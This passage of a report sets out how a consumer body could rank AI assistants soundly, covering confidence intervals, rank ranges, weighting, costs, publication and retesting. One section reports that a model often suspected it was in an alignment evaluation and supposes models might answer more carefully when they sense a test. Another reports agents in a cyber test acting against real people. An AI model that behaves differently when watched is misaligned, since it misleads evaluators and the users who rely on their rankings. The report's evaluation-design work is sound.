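(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval for 15 out of 15 is 80% to 100%. For 28 out of 40 it is 55% to 82%, compared with 56% to 84% from the usual formula. The criticism therefore matters a lot for very high or very low scores but little for one near 70%. Both papers recommend error bars on every result, and neither makes a case for ranking close rivals on 40 questions. The Wilson interval is the safer default for right-or-wrong marking with fewer than a few hundred questions. It doesn't work for marks out of 100, so a test like Which?'s needs an interval based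 on the spread of the marks.

In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published guidance on a different approach, which its *New Report* summarises. The guidance recommends that evaluators say whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the benchmark's own questions has a narrower interval, so two models can differ clearly on those questions but not on the wider set. Consumer rankings are almost always about the wider set, for which the simple formula gives valid intervals.

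The guidance also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and they usually gave narrower intervals from the same data. The method requires more assumptions, such as how difficulty varies between questions, but testers can check some of them.

Mixed models can also help in planning the next test. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, so new questions would help most there. Results on the logic problems varied more when a model answered the same question again, so repeats would help more there than on the table problems. A tester with 40 questions and no statistician can do without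 mixed models, but one with several hundred questions and repeated replies would probably benefit from them.

### Ranks as ranges

School and hospital rankings had the same problem decades earlier. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) compared English schools on their A-level results after adjusting for pupils' earlier grades. In a sample of 75 institutions, about two-thirds of pairs were too close to separate. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that such tables can be used to pick out extreme cases for further study, but not to judge each school definitively.

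Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also put intervals around the ranks of 17 New York heart surgeons. Only five surgeons were clearly in the upper or lower half, and a more cautious model reduced that to two. Other researchers had noticed that 46% of the surgeons in the state's table moved from one half to the other within a year, and blamed the way the table adjusted for how ill patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was inevitable among surgeons of similar ability.

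Later statisticians have made rank ranges easier to calculate. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe free software that compares every pair and counts the clear differences:

- best possible rank = 1 + the number of competitors that are clearly better
- worst possible rank = the total number of competitors − the number that are clearly worse

In the 2018 PISA maths tests, the United Kingdom came 13th among OECD countries, but its plausible ranks ran from 7th to 23rd. Colombia's only plausible rank was 37th. Ranks are usually least certain in the middle of a table, because many competitors there have similar scores. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) likewise found that conclusions about the best and worst countries were fairly robust.

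The same counting rules apply to the 2025 Which? test. With the assumed spread of 20 marks, a correlation of 0.5 and a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs, a gap between two tools must exceed about 9 points to be statistically significant, or 11 if one of them is AI Overviews, which answered only 28 questions.

| Assistant | Score | Published rank | Rank range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 71% | 1 | 1 to 5 |
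| AI Overviews | 70% | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Gemini | 69% | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Copilot | 68% | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Meta AI | 55% | 6 | 5 or 6 |

After the correction, neither Perplexity's lead over ChatGPT nor ChatGPT's lead over Meta AI still counts as clear. The test gives good evidence that Meta AI was worse than the top four, but little evidence about the rest of the order. In the 2026 test, all five rank ranges would be 1 to 5.

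Some testers instead let assistants with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) does for models on maths contests. Shared ranks are easier to read but can mislead. Here ChatGPT is tied with both Copilot and Meta AI, yet Copilot is clearly better than Meta AI, so no set of separate groups fits all the results. Two 95% intervals can also overlap a little even when the gap between the assistants is clear, especially if both answered the same questions, so it is better to test the gap directly.

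Rank ranges can also be far too narrow if the tester ignores that the tested subjects are only a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 language models on a test with 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model got a single rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, ranges began to overlap, and three models could each have been fourth. A ranking meant to cover "everyday questions" in general should also account for the uncertainty that comes from its choice of subjects.

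A common shortcut is to redraw the test questions at random thousands of times and record the range of ranks each assistant receives. In simulations where some models were exactly tied, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* that these ranges contained the true rank only about 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges built from pairwise tests. The pairwise tests used Holm's correction, which always finds at least as many clear differences as Bonferroni's. With 15 comparisons, Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 15, the next with 5% ÷ 14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

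A very large test can reliably detect a 0.3-point difference between two assistants, even though no user would notice it. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin, such as 2 points, and ranking one assistant above another only when the gap is clearly larger than that. The tester should set the margin before seeing the scores.

### When the weights decide

More questions can't settle a ranking that depends on how the tester weights several measures. Relum's risk scores contradicted its stated weight, but weights can decide the winner even when the arithmetic is perfect. In this invented example, each assistant comes first once:

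| Assistant | Accuracy | Clarity | Warnings | Equal weights | Accuracy 70%, others 15% each | Clarity 60%, others 20% each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 63.3 | **72.5** | 62.0 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | **70.0** | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| C | 74 | 90 | 40 | 68.0 | 71.3 | **76.8** |

The three rankings would still differ even if the marks came from 10,000 questions and had almost no sampling error, because their weights reflect different opinions about what matters. A tester can recalculate the order with several reasonable sets of weights and report any assistant whose place changes.

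Gemini's first place in the 2026 Which? test hardly depends on how the criteria are weighted. It had the highest mark, or shared it, on every criterion except clarity, where Copilot beat it by one point. Copilot could overtake it only if the weight for clarity were greater than the weights for accuracy and relevance plus nine times the weight for ethical responsibility. But 15 questions are too few to show that Gemini would also come first on a new set. The order of ChatGPT and Perplexity, which tied at 60%, depends much more on the weights. Leaving out ethical responsibility puts Perplexity ahead, while doubling the weight of that criterion puts ChatGPT ahead by almost 2 points.

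## Putting the design together, publishing it and testing again

A consumer body would need about 1,200 questions and nearly 5,000 hours of work to rank six assistants on everyday factual questions and tell apart any two that differ by about 5 points.

### A complete test of six assistants

Staff draw the questions at random from helpline notes, search logs and a survey, 200 on each of six subjects: money, consumer rights, health, news, travel, and science and technology. Each question concerns a different situation. Staff remove personal details but otherwise keep people's own words where these were recorded.

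They ask each assistant every question once, each time in a new chat, through ordinary free accounts. They keep the default settings, except that they turn memory off. This produces 7,200 replies.

If one real question in ten could lead to serious harm, a random draw would contain about 120 such questions. The design includes 200, which narrows the margin of error around an accuracy of 70% on these questions from 8 points to 6. The total score weights them at their real share of 10%, which reduces overall precision by less than a tenth of a point.

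Staff also ask 200 of the questions, half of them serious, in three wordings, three times each. The main test already supplies one of the nine replies to each question, so this adds 8 × 200 × 6, or 9,600, replies. These show how often an assistant gets a question right every time and how much its answers depend on the wording.

Two graders, working blind and separately, mark each reply in the main test as right, partly right, wrong or declined. At ten minutes a reply, this takes 2,400 hours. An automated judge marks the other 9,600 replies. It also marks the main test, so the tester can compare its marks with the graders' on 1,200 replies from each assistant. Experts check another 100 replies per assistant from the extra wordings and repeats, because the judge may do worse on a vague or misspelt question.

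| Task | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Pilot: 30 questions to all six assistants, marked twice | 66 |
| Write 1,200 questions with answers, an hour each | 1,200 |
| Have a second person check each answer, 20 minutes each | 400 |
| Write 400 extra wordings, ten minutes each | 67 |
| Ask 16,800 times and save the replies, two minutes each | 560 |
| Mark 7,200 replies twice | 2,400 |
| Have a third grader settle disputes over 10% of them | 120 |
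| Check 600 of the judge's marks | 100 |
| **Total** | **4,913** |

The times are assumptions that should be replaced with measurements from the pilot. At £40 an hour, the total cost is about £197,000, before software and legal advice. Six people could ask the main questions in one working week and the rest in about seven more working days. Some of the later replies are to the same 200 questions in their original wording, so they also serve as controls.

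The results give each assistant one rank range for accuracy and another for error rate, because ranking on accuracy alone rewards guessing. Each of the 15 pairs of assistants is therefore compared twice, making 30 comparisons. If two assistants get different marks on 20% of the questions, the test has an 80% chance of clearly showing a gap of 5.1 points between them. Within one subject, the gap would have to be at least 12 points for the same chance.

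### Where to save money

| Change | Hours saved | Smallest gap the test can reliably show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5.1 points |
| Test four assistants instead of six | 1,080 | 4.8 points |
| Have the second grader mark only a fifth of the replies | 1,060 | about 6.2 points |
| Use 600 questions instead of 1,200 | 2,180 | 7.2 points |
| Let the judge mark the main test, with experts correcting its rates | 2,100 | about 11.5 points |
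| Drop the extra wordings and repeats | 490 | 5.1 points |

Of the ways to make the test smaller, only testing fewer assistants makes the ranking more precise, because four assistants form six pairs to compare, while six form 15. The tester should drop the two assistants with the fewest users, since the test will tell those users nothing about the assistant they use.

The figure for the second grader assumes that each grader makes random mistakes on 5% of replies. These mistakes shrink the measured gaps between assistants and add noise. Double-marking a fifth of the replies is still enough to calculate kappa, so the tester would notice if the graders disagreed much more than expected.

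Letting the judge mark the main test saves less expert time than it seems to. The calculation assumes that the judge flags 20% of replies as wrong, that 80% of those flags are correct, and that 5% of the replies it passes contain an error. To correct the judge's rates, two experts mark 200 replies from each assistant, which takes 400 hours. In that time they could instead mark every reply to a 200-question test, for which the smallest reliable gap would be about 12 points. The judge's marks on another 1,000 questions therefore add very little to the ranking. A judge that made half as many mistakes would add more, but only a pilot can show how accurate the judge is.

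Dropping the extra wordings and repeats would leave the ranking as precise as before, but nobody would know whether a model that answered a question correctly was likely to do so again. The 9,600 extra replies are more than half of the total but take only a tenth of the hours, so cutting them would save little time.

A body with 2,200 hours could combine 600 questions with the lighter double marking and reliably detect gaps of about 9 points. That is enough to warn readers about a bad assistant but not to identify the best of several good ones.

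### What to publish

The tester should write the plan before asking the assistants any questions and register it with a public service that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework. The plan should list the assistants, the two measures, the subjects and their weights. It should also specify what staff will do if an app stops working or a company replaces its model during the test.

| Publish | What readers can check | Part of NIST's draft |
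| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered test plan | Whether the tester changed the rules later | Objectives |
| Sample questions, drawn at random by an outsider | Whether the questions resemble their own | Objectives |
| Product versions, settings and dates | Whether they use the same product | Running the test |
| Rubric and grader agreement | What counted as wrong, and how consistently | Running the test |
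| Raw answers with their marks | Whether they agree with the marks | Reporting |
| Results by subject, with the number of questions | Which assistant suits their needs | Reporting |
| Rank ranges | Which assistants the test can't separate | Reporting |
| Funding and other interests | Who might want a particular result | None |
| Corrections, with dates | What the tester got wrong | None |

The last column uses the outline of AI 800-2, NIST's draft practices for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 draft has sections on defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The publication list has items under each heading, but funding and corrections don't fit under any of them, probably because NIST wrote mainly for technical staff, who don't usually have to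 defend a ranking in public. The draft's practices are voluntary and were open for comment until the end of March.

Other official guidance fills only some of the gaps. The July guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. The principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, apply beyond automated tests, so they are better suited to a comparison with human graders.

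A published results table might look like this invented one, in which a gap must exceed about 4 points to count as clear:

| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Rank range for accuracy | Rank range for error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 84% | 15% | 1% | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| B | 82% | 9% | 9% | 1 to 4 | 1 or 2 |
| C | 81% | 17% | 2% | 1 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| D | 79% | 14% | 7% | 2 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
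| E | 76% | 8% | 16% | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 |
| F | 68% | 24% | 8% | 6 | 6 |

Most readers would be better off with B than with A, although a conventional list would put A first. B clearly gives fewer wrong answers, and the two are too close in accuracy to separate. F is last on both measures.

Readers should be able to trace any number in such a table to the answers behind it. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues make this possible in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, whose public platform links total scores to individual measures and transcripts for 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. They also report that their automated judge agreed with most of the experts in 83.3% of the cases reviewed (kappa 0.667).

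Publishing every answer at once would give away the questions, though. Before the test begins, the tester can split the 1,200 questions at random into an open half and a closed half. After the test, the tester publishes the open half and shows the closed half only to an independent auditor. The tester uses the closed half once more in the next round and then releases it.

### What the companies may change

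Before publication, each company receives its own assistant's replies to the open half, along with the settings, the marks and the graders' reasons. It does not receive other companies' results or its own rank. It then has perhaps ten working days to send factual corrections.

A company cannot remove a subject, withdraw its assistant or replace a bad reply with a better one from a second attempt. But it can object in public. Full Fact printed OpenAI's and Google's complaints about its trial next to the findings, which let readers weigh the complaints themselves.

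Companies will challenge only the marks that hurt them, and none will report a wrong answer that the graders accepted. If an assistant is marked wrong on 15% of the 600 questions in the open half, its maker has 90 replies to look through, and overturning six of those marks cuts the error rate on that half by one percentage point. A company with a large legal department could therefore gain a point or two over a start-up that didn't have time to check.

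To reduce this advantage, the graders re-mark all six assistants on any question whose answer the tester changes in the key. The auditor also re-marks a random sample of unchallenged replies, including some from the closed half, and publishes how many marks were too generous or too harsh. If the companies find many mistakes of one kind in the open half, such as out-of-date tax thresholds, the auditor looks for the same mistake in the closed half.

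The review also protects the tester. Stiftung Warentest's smoke detector case shows how expensive an unsuitable test condition can be, and a company that receives the settings in advance can point one out before anyone loses sales.

### Tests that look like ordinary use

Products sometimes behave differently during testing. In 2015 US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests.

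AI models can also recognise tests, even though no one programmed them to. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. A question about a late parcel looks much less like a test than those evaluations do, and recognising a test doesn't give a model facts it lacks. But a model that suspects it is being tested might search longer or add more warnings than it would for a customer.

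The best protection is to make the test resemble ordinary use. Real messages include typos, irrelevant details and half-explained problems, whereas test questions tend to be tidy and end with an instruction about the format. The 200 questions with three wordings can help to detect whether this affects an assistant's score. The tester writes one wording in the style of an exam and takes the other two from people who typed the question on their phones. All the assistants will probably do somewhat better on the exam wording because it is clearer. If five of them score 3 points higher on it and the sixth scores 12 points higher, the sixth either handles messy messages badly or answers more carefully when a question looks like an exam, and either would matter to its users.

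### Retesting and expiry dates

A ranking should show an expiry date in the same type size as its title. Six months is a reasonable limit, given how often companies update their models. The ranking should expire sooner if a company replaces the default model in its app.

Companies don't announce every change, but the tester can watch for unannounced ones with the 200 questions that staff asked repeatedly, provided they come from the closed half. Once a month, staff spend 40 hours asking each assistant these questions again in the original wording, and the judge marks the 1,200 replies.

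This works better than a new sample because the tester already knows how each assistant usually answers. If the variance between repeats is 0.02, as in the earlier invented example, the monthly check can reliably detect a change of about 4 points on these questions. That figure allows a 1% chance of a false alarm for each assistant, or about a 6% chance each month of at least one false alarm among the six. An alarm means only that the product has probably changed. Because the company behind the judge may have updated the judge instead, staff should mark some of the replies themselves before telling readers that the ranking no longer holds.

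A full second round uses the closed half and 600 new questions, and takes about 4,100 hours. Comparing an assistant's scores on the old and new questions can reveal a leak. With 600 of each, however, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so a small advantage would go unnoticed.

New questions don't prevent a company from training towards the marking criteria. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people are rewarded for meeting it. In Which?'s 2026 money test, Perplexity scored 60% overall, partly because it got only 47% for ethical responsibility. If its maker raised that mark to 69% by adding a suitable warning to every answer, the total would rise to 64%, ahead of AI Overviews, even though the answers would be no more accurate. Some of that gain would be deserved, since the warnings may help people. But if every assistant does the same, the criterion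 no longer separates them, and the tester should replace it or give it less weight.

Benchmark companies already retire tests often. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 tests as "legacy" and nine in the firm's current main index. Four of those nine are newer or harder versions of legacy tests. A consumer ranking doesn't need to get harder just because the assistants improve. If all six answer 97% of everyday questions correctly, the tester should tell readers that and can spend the money on serious questions instead.

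### Who could run it

Four kinds of organisation already do part of this work.

| Operator | Funding | Access to the systems | Main doubt about independence | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Fact | Charity | Puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day | Its fact checks compete with chatbots for readers | First report published in October 2026 |
| EBU | Public broadcasters | Free consumer versions | Members want payment and regulation | Seeking ways to continue, as of October 2025 |
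| MLCommons | Sponsors | Tests publicly available systems with hidden prompts | Tested companies help to develop the benchmark | 109 models tested |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Some models before release | Close work with developers; political priorities | Running, mostly on capabilities and security |

Full Fact's benchmark is the closest to the design in subject matter, and it has now produced results. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which Full Fact staff asked leading models the same questions every day. They marked replies to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

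Repeating the questions daily helps detect chatbots whose answers change. It does little to make a ranking more reliable, because with 22 questions the margin of error around an accuracy of 70% is about 19 percentage points, however many days the test runs. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promised a public, auditable benchmark, and the organisation does publish its questions and model answers. Companies can now correct their chatbots' answers to those 22 questions, so later reports will also need new ones. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year and could add a closed set of questions to them.

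The EBU has the most graders. Its 271 journalists could complete the 2,400 hours of marking in about nine hours each, if everyday questions take ten minutes rather than the several hours that some news answers needed. When the EBU published its study in October 2025, it said that continued independent monitoring was essential and was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Broadcasters would be better as graders than as owners of the test, because their dispute with AI companies over payment would raise doubts about every result.

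MLCommons, an industry body, has already solved some of the practical problems. MLCommons says its AILuminate benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. Developers can use the public prompts to improve their systems, and the private ones make it harder to train for the official test. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) adds that the tested models get no advance access to the official prompts or to the model that evaluates the replies.

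However, AILuminate measures harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime and hate, not whether ordinary answers are true. It also grades each system against a reference. If the reference gave harmful replies 2% of the time, a system with a rate from 1% to 3% would be "Good". Broad grades like these avoid false precision. But several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the grades give a reader little help in choosing between them.

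MLCommons also depends on the industry it tests. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* thanks its sponsors and lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among the organisations whose staff have taken part in the working group, alongside universities and NewsGuard. The AI companies' expertise is useful for writing a standard, but they shouldn't have a vote on the criteria for a consumer ranking.

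Government institutes have money and unusual access, but everyday reliability isn't their main job. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after release and works with the developers to strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

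According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), its US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models on software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and also evaluates national security risks, Chinese models and the security of agents. NIST has started a separate programme that keeps test data hidden from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it begins with models that interpret images as well as text. NIST could eventually test answers to factual questions the same way, but people would obviously be suspicious of a government that marks answers about its own policies.

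None of these organisations should run the whole test alone. Full Fact or a consumer body could own the ranking. Broadcasters and helpline specialists could grade the answers, and a university could draw the questions, calculate the rank ranges and audit the closed half. A foundation or a public research council could pay for two or three rounds in advance, so that an unwelcome result couldn't end the project. The contract should give the funder no right to see the scores before the public does and bar money from any company whose assistant is in the table.
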